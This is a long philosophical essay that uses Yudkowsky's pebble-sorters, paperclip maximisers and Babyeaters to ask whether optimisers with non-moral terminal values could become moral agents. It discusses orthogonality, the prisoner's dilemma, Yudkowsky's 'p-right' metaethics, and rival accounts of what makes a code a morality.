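# Can non-human optimisers with non-moral values become moral agents?

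## Optimisers, their values and what a moral agent is

Whether a mind with no moral concerns could become a moral agent is a question in both ethics and metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Suppose a very capable mind wants only one thing, correct heaps of pebbles, and finds the best gravel for miles around beneath a valley where a few thousand people live. The mind has nothing against them, but it wants the gravel, and its values give no weight to their deaths. Could it still come to treat the villagers decently, or even to care whether it did? And if it dug up the valley with everyone in it, would it have done something wrong, or would it be no more capable of wrongdoing than a flood?

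Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, invented the pebble-sorters in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a story about a species whose only ultimate concern is the size of its pebble heaps. They make a good test case because their goal is plainly neither moral nor immoral.

### Optimisers and what they value

A pebble-sorter is an optimiser, which is anything that reliably steers the world towards some outcomes over others, whether or not it thinks or feels. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes measuring an optimiser's strength by how unlikely its results would be by chance. An optimiser is stronger when a smaller fraction of all possible outcomes rank at least as high, on its own ordering, as the actual outcome.

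Suppose the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. There are 25 primes between 1 and 100, so a heap of random size in that range has a one in four chance of being correct. The probability that ten random heaps are all correct is (1/4)^10, or a little under one in a million. Yudkowsky measures optimisation in bits, the number of halvings needed to get from 1 to that probability, so a pebble-sorter that makes ten correct heaps out of ten scores 20 bits.

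This measure doesn't require a mind, so natural selection counts as an optimiser even though it produced rabbits without planning them. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) goes further and drops the separate optimiser. It defines an "optimizing system" as any physical system that tends to end up in a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. A growing tree qualifies, since it keeps growing upwards if some bark is pulled off, and so does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Nobody thinks the ball has moral obligations, so being an optimiser can't be enough to make something a candidate for moral agency. The hard cases are optimisers like the pebble-sorter, which have some picture of what they want and make plans to get it.

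An agent that plans has both terminal values, which are things it wants for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are things it wants because they help it get something else it wants. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a shopper who pockets the car keys in order to drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper no longer has a reason to drive there, and so no longer has a reason to carry the keys.

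The same essay gives the distinction a formal version. The agent assigns each outcome O a utility U(O), a number for how much it wants that outcome. It also has beliefs about how probable each outcome is given each action, written P(O | A). The expected utility of an action is then

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and the agent takes the action that scores highest. Yudkowsky's illustration is a person whose sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. If she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, then giving the drug scores 0.9, withholding it scores 0.3, and she gets the drug. Terminal values sit in U. Penicillin appears nowhere in U. Its value comes entirely from the probabilities, and it would vanish if her sibling came to believe that penicillin makes pneumonia worse.

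A pebble-sorter at the bedside, whose U counts only correct heaps, would make the same calculation. It would also give the penicillin if it expected more correct heaps with the sister alive than with her dead, perhaps because she runs a quarry. If she retired, it would lose that reason to treat her.

A non-moral value is a terminal value that involves no concern for the welfare, rights or claims of others, such as a pebble-sorter's love of correct heaps. It differs from selfishness, because a pebble-sorter might die for a large enough heap and need not enjoy sorting. It also differs from malice, because wanting other people to suffer involves attention to their welfare.

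In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that, however intelligent or unintelligent an agent is, it could in principle have almost any final goal (his term for a terminal value), even counting grains of sand. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which leaves open whether a highly intelligent agent with that goal would also be fully rational.

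### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. An adult who shakes a crying baby wrongs the baby, but a baby who kicks over a lamp and burns the house down wrongs nobody, however much damage the fire does.

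The American philosopher Tom Regan, in a text that follows the *Introduction to Part One* of an anthology on animal ethics, distinguishes moral agents by their abilities. They can use impartial moral principles to decide what to do, and can then freely act on that decision or fail to. These abilities make it fair to hold them accountable. An infant has neither ability, so on Regan's view its acts are neither right nor wrong. He adds that moral agents may still have to use force to stop a moral patient from doing harm. The villagers can therefore defend the valley without first settling what the pebble-sorter is. But whether they can sensibly blame it, or tell it that it owes them something, depends on what it is.

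Regan uses the word "patient" only for those who are not agents. Others use it more widely. The review of Mark Rowlands's book *Can Animals Be Moral?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defines a moral patient as anyone whose interests deserve consideration, so an ordinary adult is both agent and patient. The wider sense is more useful for unfamiliar minds because it allows a being to be an agent without being a patient, or the reverse. For example, a pebble-sorter that felt nothing might conceivably be a moral agent but not a moral patient.

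"Agent" also has a plainer sense, which covers anything that does things on purpose. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that toddlers are agents in this sense but not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. The pebble-sorter is certainly an agent in this sense, and probably a much more capable one than any toddler.

### Three questions about becoming moral

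Semler also finds that philosophers have put several different things into "moral agency": having obligations, being accountable, being open to praise and blame, being competent in moral matters. At least some of these seem to come apart. The everyday phrase "become moral" is looser still, and when somebody asks whether a pebble-sorter could become moral they may be asking any of these:

- Can it come to moral conduct, that is, to doing what morality requires from whatever motive?
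- Can it come to moral motivation, that is, to doing what morality requires because morality requires it, or for the sake of those affected?
- Can it come to moral agency, so that moral requirements bind it and it has to answer for breaking them?

The answers can differ. Suppose a woman breaks her leg in a quarry at dusk. A man walking past hears her shouting but goes home because he doesn't want to be late for dinner. Her dog stays pressed against her all night. In the morning, a pebble-sorter carries her down to the road because it expects a death to close the quarry. The pebble-sorter does exactly what morality asks, but it does so for the sake of its heaps. The dog may have a moral motive if it stays out of compassion, but nobody would put it on trial for wandering off. The man neither acts well nor has a good motive, yet he is clearly the one who has to answer for what he did.

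The pebble-sorter's rescue doesn't meet the standard that the philosopher Tom Sorell sets out in IAI's *Sorell vs Rowlands*, which is that morality requires getting the right results for the right reasons. Self-interest usually isn't such a reason, and the pebble-sorter's concern for its heaps presumably isn't either.

The dog is the disputable case. Rowlands (2012) argues that an animal can be a "moral subject", a being that is at least sometimes motivated by moral considerations, without being a moral agent. By such motives he means emotions with a moral content, such as sympathy. *Animal Morality*, a paper sympathetic to this view, cites studies in which animals, including rats, helped others for no direct gain or even at a loss. These findings rule out the simplest selfish explanation, but they don't establish what motivated the animals, since anyone watching the pebble-sorter carry the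 woman down the hill would also have thought it was acting out of kindness.

The man who went home did not act on the woman's need, but he could have, and blaming him seems to depend on that. Semler's definition also requires only the capacity to act morally. It counts something as a moral agent if it is able to act on moral reasons and to bear responsibility for what it does. So a pebble-sorter that never acted from a moral reason might still be a moral agent, while one that was incapable of doing so would not be, even if it rescued many people from quarries.

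### The prisoner's dilemma

Moral conduct looks like the easiest of these for a pebble-sorter to reach, because it requires only the right incentives. In the quarry, the pebble-sorter happened to have them. Often, though, incentives work against moral conduct. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners slightly later.

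The prisoner's dilemma can also be set in the valley. The villagers have fallen ill, and the pebble-sorter knows how to make a medicine. They agree that, at the same hour, the villagers will leave a load of gravel at one end of the valley and the pebble-sorter will leave a load of medicine at the other. They will never deal with each other again. The villagers could have spent the digging time nursing the sick, and the pebble-sorter could have spent the brewing time on heaps. Each side cooperates by leaving its load and defects by leaving nothing. The payoffs below are the usual illustrative ones, which the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* also uses. Each cell gives the villagers' payoff in lives saved, then the pebble-sorter's in correct heaps.

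| | Pebble-sorter cooperates | Pebble-sorter defects |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Villagers defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the villagers leave the gravel, the pebble-sorter gets 3 heaps by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If they leave nothing, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so the pebble-sorter doesn't need to guess what the villagers will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The villagers face the same numbers, so defection dominates for them too. Both sides defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

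The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. T is the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). The argument never compares one player's payoffs with the other's, so nobody has to decide how many heaps a life is worth. It also doesn't depend on mistrust, since a pebble-sorter certain that the villagers would cooperate would still defect, to get 5 instead of 3.

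Players can face a prisoner's dilemma without being selfish, as the villagers in this example do while trying to save one another's lives. Some concern for how the other side fares would free them from it, because that would change the payoffs. Human players nearly always have a little of this concern. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that the story of the two prisoners requires readers to pretend they don't care at all about the other prisoner, which they can't do.

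Yudkowsky's own version removes the need to pretend. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and humanity can produce the only cure only by working with a being that cares about nothing except the number of paperclips in its own universe. (He says an alien that only sorts pebbles would do just as well.) If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the being gets two paperclips. If humanity alone defects, three billion live and the being gets none. If the being alone defects, nobody is saved and it gets three. If both defect, a billion people live and it gets one. Yudkowsky picked these numbers to make readers indignant, since giving up a billion lives for two paperclips does not feel decent. Cooperating is therefore not the same as acting morally. In a single play against such a being, defecting can look both right and advantageous, but if both sides defect, a billion people die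 whom mutual cooperation would have saved. Yudkowsky left the problem open. When a reader took him to be recommending defection, he replied that he hadn't said he would defect.

Both stories rule out the usual remedies. The players meet only once, and neither can make a binding promise. Under those conditions, a pebble-sorter that can compare the payoffs will keep its medicine.

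## The pebble-sorting story and what it argues

The pebble-sorter in the valley has so far been little more than a goal and a planner. Yudkowsky's original pebble-sorters, in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, have a history, wars, schools of philosophy and a project to build thinking machines. The story is only about a thousand words long, and much of its argument lies in arithmetic that Yudkowsky leaves the reader to do.

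### The heaps of 91 and 1957

The pebble-sorters think the only good reason to eat, mate or trade is that it helps them sort. Yet they can't explain what makes a heap correct and rely on intuition, which worked well enough for early heaps of 23 or 29 but less well as the heaps grew.

Three thousand years ago a leader called Biko made a heap of 91 pebbles and declared it correct, and his followers made many more. Over the following centuries, as the Bikonians lost power, the best-educated pebble-sorters began to feel that 91 was wrong. Eventually they scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's own, which was made of gemstones, each of a different type and colour. They did so with some regret, because a few of the heaps were great works of art. No civilisation since has seriously defended heaps of 91.

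The next great dispute, over heaps of 1957 pebbles, led to a nuclear war between two countries. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19. This persuaded even the philosopher's own country, which had favoured 1957, to agree reluctantly to stop building such heaps for the time being.

Yudkowsky never explains why two small heaps should end a war. The hidden rule is that a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles, a number above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. A heap of 1957 is incorrect because 19 × 103 = 1900 + 57 = 1957, so anyone can lay it out in 19 equal rows of 103. A heap of 91 is also incorrect, because it makes seven rows of 13. Heaps of 23 and 29 are correct because they can't form equal rows, except as a single line or as rows of one pebble.

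The arithmetic also explains why the pebble-sorters went wrong where they did. To test whether a number is prime, you only need to divide it by each prime up to its square root. The square root of 91 is about 9.5, so the primes to try are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and 7 divides it exactly. The square root of 1957 is about 44, and the first prime that divides it exactly is 19. The factors of a large heap can take longer to find. But once somebody has found them, checking them takes a single multiplication, which everyone could do with the philosopher's two heaps.

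One reader complained in the comments that a species with computers should have noticed that it prefers heaps with a prime number of pebbles. That's fair, though another reader admitted to finishing the story without noticing this.

### The Heap Relativists and the machines

Some pebble-sorting philosophers, the Heap Relativists, deny that any of this was progress. They think opinions about heaps have drifted, and that each age believes it has advanced because it condemns the ages that differed from it. When their opponents cry "But… 13!", meaning that 13 is a factor of 91 and so 91 isn't prime, the Relativists dismiss it as one more convention. They hope their view will prevent another war, but most pebble-sorters consider it a philosophy of despair.

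The quarrel becomes urgent because the species may soon build artificial intelligences that can improve themselves. The Relativists warn that such a machine might decide that heaps of 8 are correct, and they want bombs strapped to the computers so that they can force it to make heaps of 7. Everyone else finds it absurd that a mind the size of a planet could believe in 8. They reason that even if Biko had built a machine to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would have grown clever enough to see the mistake and changed its own goal to heaps of 101 or 103.

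The pebble-sorters have evidence for their view that "smarter minds equal smarter heaps". Richer and better-educated civilisations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors fought over. The sorters' nearest animal relatives, the Pebpanzees, make only heaps of 2 or 3 and the occasional foolish 9, while fish make none. The sorters see no reason for this trend to stop.

Both camps are partly right. The Relativists are right to worry about the machines, but they are wrong about 91, which is 7 × 13 regardless of prevailing opinion. The majority correctly reject heaps of 8 but wrongly conclude that a clever machine won't make them.

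### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky tells the story without stating its premises. They come to something like this:

1. The pebble-sorters argue about heaps, learn from their arguments and make real progress.
2. Their standard has a definite content, primality, although they can't state it.
3. A mind can grasp that standard perfectly well and have no wish to follow it.
4. So when a species grows more intelligent and agrees more about its values, this doesn't show that other intelligent minds will share them.

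The first two premises matter because they make the pebble-sorters' confidence reasonable. The pebble-sorters are making real discoveries about heap sizes, and cleverer pebble-sorters make more of them. To them, this looks very much like evidence that any clever mind would come to favour the same heaps. If heap sizes were just a fashion, nobody would expect strangers to adopt them.

The reader's own case supports the third premise. Anyone who has followed the division above understands correct heaps better than Biko did, but probably feels no motivation to build them. One commenter under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* argued that a superintelligent machine, told to make "correct" heaps, would easily work out that its builders meant primes. Another replied that nobody doubts the machine would know what its makers want, but that it might not care. The first commenter has a point if the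 machine already aims at whatever pebble-sorters mean by "correct", since extra intelligence would then help, but somebody has to give it that aim first.

Greater intelligence leads to better heaps among the pebble-sorters because they all start with the same passion for sorting pebbles, much as it leads to better chess among chess players. A fish that became a genius would have no reason to take up pebbles. The trend impresses the pebble-sorters, but they have never met an intelligent mind that had no interest in pebbles.

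The story works as a counterexample to their inference, but it doesn't establish that morality is like primality in the relevant way. Readers raised two differences. One is that people may have no hidden rule in common. Cleverer pebble-sorters would settle all their disputes, but some human disagreements may be too fundamental for intelligence to settle. If so, the second premise fails for human morality, but that gives no reason to hope that other minds will converge on human values, because humans wouldn't even converge with one another.

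The other difference is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky. The pebble-sorters give no reason for caring about primes, while people who argue about morality try to give reasons. A philosopher might hold that moral reasons, unlike facts about prime numbers, would motivate any mind that reasoned well enough. The story assumes that better reasoning wouldn't change the pebble-sorters' values, though whether it would is a large question.

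In February 2026 a writer on LessWrong, a forum for discussions of rationality and AI, asked whether a creature with a value as fixed as the pebble-sorters' could be sentient. The writer thought that people's deepest desire is to want and value things, and that everything else they care about shifts over time. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that a creature with feelings couldn't have one fixed passion. The argument doesn't need feelings anyway, because an unfeeling machine that understood primes and steered towards heaps of 8 would be just as good a counterexample.

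Yudkowsky has since drawn a stronger conclusion from much the same story. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with the AI researcher Nate Soares, describes aliens who care about the exact number of stones in their nests. In a passage that a reader quotes in LessWrong's *iabied misc discussion thread*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most alien species probably wouldn't choose homes with a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other things to want. They think that, for similar reasons, most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods wouldn't choose a future full of happy, free people.

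That goes from "need not share our values" to "probably won't", which requires a further premise about how minds get their values. The reader who quoted the passage grants that a narrow target is easier to miss, but thinks narrowness alone doesn't show that the people aiming at it will fail. Another contributor adds that treating every possible mind as equally likely is unrealistic. The pebble-sorting story can't settle this dispute, which depends on how well builders can give a machine the values they intend.

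### Right and p-right

Yudkowsky thinks that a human and a pebble-sorter who met would not be disagreeing about anything. In *The Meaning of Right*, a post from July 2008, he had asked what "should" means, and in the two weeks after the story he applied his theory to the pebble-sorters. He uses "p-right" for what their standard recommends, and adds the same prefix to other words, as in "p-should" and "p-better".

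A pebble-sorter with a heap of 38 pebbles thinks that it p-should split the heap into two heaps of 19, and that this needs no further justification, since 19 is p-correct and 38 isn't. To a human this is pointless. But the human is talking about what is right, which has to do with people living, being happy and controlling their own lives, while the pebble-sorter is talking about what is p-right, which has to do with prime numbers. Each could accept everything the other says, including that one p-should split the heap and that doing so isn't something anyone should do.

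The same goes for the valley. The villagers say it would be wrong to dig them up, and the pebble-sorter says it would be p-right. Both statements are true, and a well-informed pebble-sorter could agree with both as it started digging. The two sides are in conflict because they can't both have the valley, but they don't disagree about any fact. Yudkowsky compares this with natural selection, which doesn't prevent a wounded gazelle from dying in agony even when the pain no longer serves any purpose, but has no rival opinion about whether that is good.

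Yudkowsky is also serious in saying that humans are better than pebble-sorters, because humans care about sentient lives and pebble-sorters don't. Pebble-sorters are p-better than humans, since they care about heaps, but he doesn't think this cancels out humans being better, because p-betterness is about pebbles and so doesn't bear on the question of which is better.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think that human values are right because humans hold them. If every pebble-sorter developed a taste for 91, it still wouldn't be prime, because it is 7 × 13. Likewise, he thinks cruelty would still be wrong if a drug gave every human a taste for it. In his view, humans were lucky to start out caring about things like happiness.

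Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in his December 2012 essay *By Which It May Be Judged*. If a table has two apples in one heap and three in another, the product of the two numbers is 6, but nobody will find a 6 by searching the table. He thinks moral words likewise refer to something logical, roughly a function that takes in a situation and gives a verdict.

Yudkowsky's example is three people who spot a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. One of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Yudkowsky says that fairness in this simple case means a third each, even if Zaire protests. He argues that "fair" can't just mean whatever everyone calls fair, because that would be like defining an invented word, "fzeem", as whatever everyone thinks is fzeem, which gives them nothing to think about.

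### The charge of relativism

Many readers thought this was relativism with a prefix added to the moral terms. Yudkowsky's account reads just as well if "right" is replaced with "p-right" and humans with pebble-sorters. In the swapped version, pebble-sorters have received a great p-gift, are p-better than humans, and can ask who cares about being merely better. An account that works equally well for both sides seems to support neither, in which case "humans are better" is only what a human would be expected to say.

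A commenter under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* wrote a sequel based on the swap. In it, a pebble-sorting researcher tells a Heap Relativist that "right" means the computation pebble-sorters use to judge heaps. The Relativist objects that an alien race called humans might be as happy with nine pebbles as with seven. The researcher agrees, but replies that the humans aren't right. The researcher then builds a machine that carries out the species' values perfectly. The Relativist, the last pebble-sorter alive, is enlightened as the machine starts turning the Relativist's body into a heap of 300,007 pebbles.

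Another reader made the complaint with an example from physics. Suppose five years pass on Earth while one passes on a fast spaceship. People on Earth could define "year" by their own clocks and call the travellers' unit an "s-year". They could then claim that time isn't relative and that travellers who think one year has passed are mistaken, but they would only have changed the vocabulary.

Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry but denies that it makes him a relativist. The swapped version is true, but it's about primes. A relativist thinks the truth of a moral claim depends on who is judging, so digging up the valley could be wrong for the villagers and right for the pebble-sorter. Yudkowsky thinks it's wrong whoever is judging, and that the pebble-sorter can correctly call it p-right, but not right. He agreed with a reader who said that calling him a moral relativist because a pebble-sorter might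 care about primes is like calling him a relativist about primes because a human might care about morality.

Someone might still ask whether it is *really* better to save the villagers than to make heaps. Yudkowsky discusses this question in *By Which It May Be Judged*, using a paperclip-maximising machine instead of the pebble-sorters. He answers that "really better" has to mean something. Once the person asking says what it means, they will have another standard for answering the question, probably one that ranks life above paperclips.

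This is a good reply to anyone who reasons like the Heap Relativists, who saw heaps of 91 go in and out of fashion and concluded that nothing made 91 incorrect. The same inference about cruelty would be no better. Judgments based on a standard also don't become false just because some mind doesn't care about that standard.

The reply is weaker on why "right" refers to this standard and not another. On Yudkowsky's theory, the word refers to life, happiness and so on because the speaker's own moral judgement is about those things once its confusions are sorted out. Someone whose deepest values favoured murder would mean something else by "right", and could truly say "murder is right" in that slightly different language. So the speaker's values are no longer part of the meaning of moral claims, but they still explain why the claims have that meaning.

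It seems to follow that nobody's deepest values could be wrong, though people could misjudge what those values were or reason badly from them. Yet many people feel that they can at least wonder whether their deepest values are wrong. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people can't read their own source code, so they would still ask whether even a correct formula for rightness was really right. That would explain why people have the doubt, but it doesn't show that the doubt is unfounded.

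The theory also has an odd consequence for human arguments. Suppose two neighbours would still disagree about abortion after learning every relevant fact and correcting every mistake in their reasoning. Yudkowsky allows that people who argue about fairness may be reasoning badly from the same standard, or may be wrong about the facts. Otherwise, he thinks they have attached different standards to the same word and simply want different things. That is plausible for a human and a pebble-sorter, but much less so for the neighbours, who think they are arguing about a single question and that one of them is wrong.

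Some philosophers have compared Yudkowsky's view to rigid designation, the idea that a term refers to the same thing in every possible situation. He replied that he doesn't care about the word "fair", only about fairness. But a mind could follow many other standards, and his reply doesn't explain why fairness should have any authority over a mind that follows one of them.

Yudkowsky says that logical facts affect the world only where something computes them, and that the paperclip machine doesn't compute what is right any more than a pocket calculator does. The villagers could therefore prove to the pebble-sorter that digging up the valley was wrong, and it could check the proof, agree and carry on digging. If he is correct, learning the moral truth wouldn't by itself give an optimiser any reason it cared about.

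### What Yudkowsky leaves out

Yudkowsky describes what pebble-sorters value but says almost nothing about how they treat one another, which bears on whether p-rightness counts as a morality. They have an economy, so presumably they make bargains, but no pebble-sorter in the story keeps a promise, nurses a sick neighbour or meets a lost stranger. Since they eat and trade only for the sake of sorting, perhaps they look after one another only for that reason too.

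One reader guessed that a machine acting on the pebble-sorters' wishes would generally prevent murder, because dead pebble-sorters can't sort. Another invented a sage who taught that every heap eventually perishes and that the path to enlightenment was to build none, until the other pebble-sorters killed him. "As well they Pebblesorter::should have!" Yudkowsky replied. In the programming language C++, a double colon shows which part of a program a name belongs to, since the same name can mean something different elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's terms, the killing was p-right, meaning right by the pebble-sorters' standard, but it was also wrong. Their goal gives them a reason to protect a good sorter, but not someone who persuades others to stop sorting.

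Yudkowsky's account lets him condemn what the killers did, but that doesn't settle whether they would be responsible for it. He also condemns natural selection as wasteful and merciless, and nobody can hold natural selection responsible. The pebble-sorters are better candidates for blame than natural selection, because they felt some regret over Biko's heaps and they follow arguments. They ended a nuclear war because a philosopher showed them a multiplication, but every argument that moves them in the story is about pebbles.

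## Whether pebble-sorting is a morality

Yudkowsky calls the pebble-sorters' standard "p-right", but that name doesn't settle whether the standard is a strange morality or not a morality at all. The pebble-sorters treat it much as people treat morality: they argue about it, condemn their ancestors by it and have fought a nuclear war over it. If that is enough to make it a morality, they already have moral beliefs, though very odd ones. Otherwise, they would have to gain something they now lack before they had any moral beliefs.

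In *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, Volkov (2026) distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a group's morality is whatever the group takes to be morally significant, so a historian can write about the morality of Roman slave-owners without endorsing any of it. In the normative sense, morality consists of the norms that any moral agent would endorse under the right conditions.

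Whether pebble-sorting is a morality is in doubt only in the descriptive sense of the word. The descriptive definition assumes that someone can already tell which of a group's concerns are moral. Nobody can do that with an alien species, so a visitor would need a test. Philosophers have looked for one in what a code is about, what attitude people take towards it, and what it does for them.

### Content: harm, welfare and fairness

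The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought a moral belief had to be about certain things. Her essay "Moral Beliefs" (1959) describes a man who thinks it a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour and praises others for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains her argument that, however strongly the man feels, he has no moral belief about clasping unless he can connect it with human good or harm.

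Foot supported this by comparing "morally good" with "proud", because she thought both terms are limited in what they can apply to. A gardener who thinks her pumpkin has won first prize can be proud of it, but if she learns that someone else's pumpkin won, she can't intelligibly go on being proud of winning. Nor can people be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless the movement is hard for them, as it might be after a stroke. People can be proud only of something they see as their own achievement or advantage, so a warm feeling isn't enough for pride.

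Pebble-sorting seems to fall outside those limits, since a heap of 19 does nobody any good. A pebble-sorter might answer that its life goes badly without correct heaps. But it doesn't think 19 is correct because sorters benefit from it, and it would give up its life for a large enough heap. (Foot wrote of *human* good and harm, which would exclude every alien code at a stroke. The fairer test is the good or harm of anyone who can suffer it.)

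The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought it was arbitrary to tie morality to a topic. The philosopher Mary Midgley, in *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*, quotes his 1968 review of a book by Geoffrey Warnock, who had made human happiness and interests the most important mark of a moral view. Hare warned that philosophers might end up with "morality" labelled in a showcase, while passers-by who still cared deeply about how they ought to live would say they didn't believe in making moral judgements, and walk on.

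Midgley found these passers-by odd. She suspected that they really objected to conventional judgements, not to judgements about human happiness. That is plausible for people, but a pebble-sorter would mean it literally. It could agree that heaps aren't a "moral" matter and still think them the only thing worth living for. Hare's objection shows that the label gives a pebble-sorter no reason to change its behaviour, but not that the label is wrong.

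A descriptive account has more trouble with people who moralise about things that seem to harm nobody. The primatologist Frans de Waal limits morality to helping and hurting others. In a passage quoted in Miller's *Decolonizing the Demarcation of the Ethical*, he concludes that people who invoke morality over same-sex marriage are only putting social conventions into moral language. Those people consider their belief a moral one, so anyone who holds the content account must either tell them they are mistaken about what kind of belief it is, or broaden "harm" to cover whatever worries them. But with so broad a definition, a pebble-sorter could claim that a heap of 91 harms the universe.

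### Form: universal and overriding

According to Midgley's summary of Hare, people's moral principles are the universal principles they act on. A principle is universal if its holder applies it to everyone in the same position. Hare also took moral principles to be overriding, meaning that they take precedence when they conflict with the holder's other aims. A man who condemns lying only when others do it has no universal principle against lying, and if he drops the principle whenever it disadvantages him, it isn't overriding either.

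These criteria don't restrict the subject matter of a morality, so the pebble-sorters easily meet them. They think everyone p-should build correct heaps, and they put sorting before everything else.

Foot replied that never treading on the lines between paving stones wouldn't be a moral principle, even for someone who always kept to it and expected others to do the same. Hare was willing to accept such oddities. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, he found it intelligible to claim that running round a tree right-handed is wrong, whereas Foot did not. Readers of Yudkowsky's story easily understand the pebble-sorters, which favours Hare, though people can understand a principle without recognising it as a moral one. Warnock thought that awe, authority and demands on other people might be signs of obsession, compulsion or taboo if no belief about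 human happiness lay behind them. By that standard, pebble-sorting looks more like a compulsion than a morality.

The form account may also be too strict. Warnock denied that moral considerations must override all others. A painter might admit that it is wrong to leave her sick father but go to Paris anyway because she thinks her painting matters more. She seems to have a morality that she ranks below art, but on Hare's account her real moral principle is the one she acted on when she left.

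Midgley's proposal lies between the two accounts. She thinks the word "moral" mainly marks a certain seriousness and importance, and that morality is linked to human happiness because human happiness matters overwhelmingly. This explains why the paving-stone example fails, since paving stones don't matter much to anyone, but it doesn't settle the case of the pebble-sorters, to whom heaps matter more than anything. If something only has to be important to the holder, the pebble-sorters have a morality, as Hare would say. If it has to be important in fact, Midgley needs something like Foot's restriction to explain why heaps aren't.

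### Function: living together

A code might instead count as a morality because it lets beings with different interests live together. The philosopher David Copp defends an account of this kind, and many researchers who study the evolution of morality assume one. Miller's examples include the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who defines moral systems as sets of values, norms, practices and psychological mechanisms that together restrain self-interest and make cooperative societies possible. Another is Michael Tomasello, who studies how human cooperation evolved and assumes that human morality is a form of cooperation.

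This test suits alien cases well because it doesn't require the aliens to share human concerns. It also excludes the pebble-sorters' standard for heaps, which doesn't cover how sorters should treat each other. Agreement about heaps of 1957 pebbles ended their war, but the war had been about those heaps. The pebble-sorters may well have other rules, such as rules against theft or breaking bargains, that keep the peace between rival builders. Those rules could be a morality by this test even if every sorter followed them only for the sake of its heaps.

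Cooperative behaviour alone can't be enough for a morality, since bees cooperate and presumably have none. Volkov reviews critics who make this point against mathematical models in which cooperation spreads because it benefits those who cooperate. One of them, the philosopher Justin D'Arms, objects that such models leave no need for guilt, since someone who lost out by demanding more than half of a windfall would only have to notice the loss. The function account is therefore stronger if it requires rules that people hold themselves and one another to.

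Miller objects that defining morality as cooperation leaves out too much. In one example, Sally lives by a lake where beavers have built a dam, and the rising water will soon flood her home. She wonders whether she may destroy the dam. Most people would think this is at least partly a moral question, because destroying the dam would affect the beavers. But cooperation requires agents who can make decisions and give consent, and Miller thinks beavers can't do either. If all moral problems are problems of cooperation, there can't be one between Sally and the beavers. Eating meat would likewise raise moral questions about people's health or the environment, but none about the animals. Miller would rather define morality in terms of harmony, an American Indian concept that gives animals, plants and ecosystems a place of their own.

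A defender can accept the exclusion or look for indirect links to cooperation, as the psychologist Joshua Greene does. Miller thinks that accepting the exclusion narrows the subject and that looking for indirect links is ad hoc. In the valley, the villagers' babies can't agree to anything, so a cooperation theorist might use an indirect link and say that killing them is a moral matter because it would enrage their parents. That argument protects the babies for the wrong reason, and it wouldn't protect an orphan.

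The objection is weaker if the test applies to a whole code instead of to each problem. A code that lets the villagers live together can include a rule against cruelty to beavers, even though the beavers never agreed to it. The function account would then explain what makes the code a morality without limiting what its rules can be about.

### Five cases

The pebble-sorters are one test of these accounts, and four other cases help to show where they differ.

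The paperclip maximiser considered here doesn't regard paperclips as an ideal. It feels no guilt when it makes too few and doesn't blame anyone for making staples. Its goal governs everything it does, but it has no view about what others ought to do, so it lacks the universal principle that Hare's account requires. It also has no concern for welfare and no rules for living with others. Natural selection has no morality for a simpler reason, which is that it has no principles at all, though it may have produced creatures that do.

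The Babyeaters come from Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). In its opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human starship meets a crystalline species whose adults eat nearly all their children. The children can talk, and they scream as they die. Their parents love them and regard the killing as a noble sacrifice. The custom began among early farmers who kept their young in communal pens and couldn't grow enough food. The tribe did better if adults thinned the young, and it treated any parent who hid a child as a traitor. Honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe later grew out of the same emotions, and the Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". They could now alter their bodies to have one child each, but choose not to.

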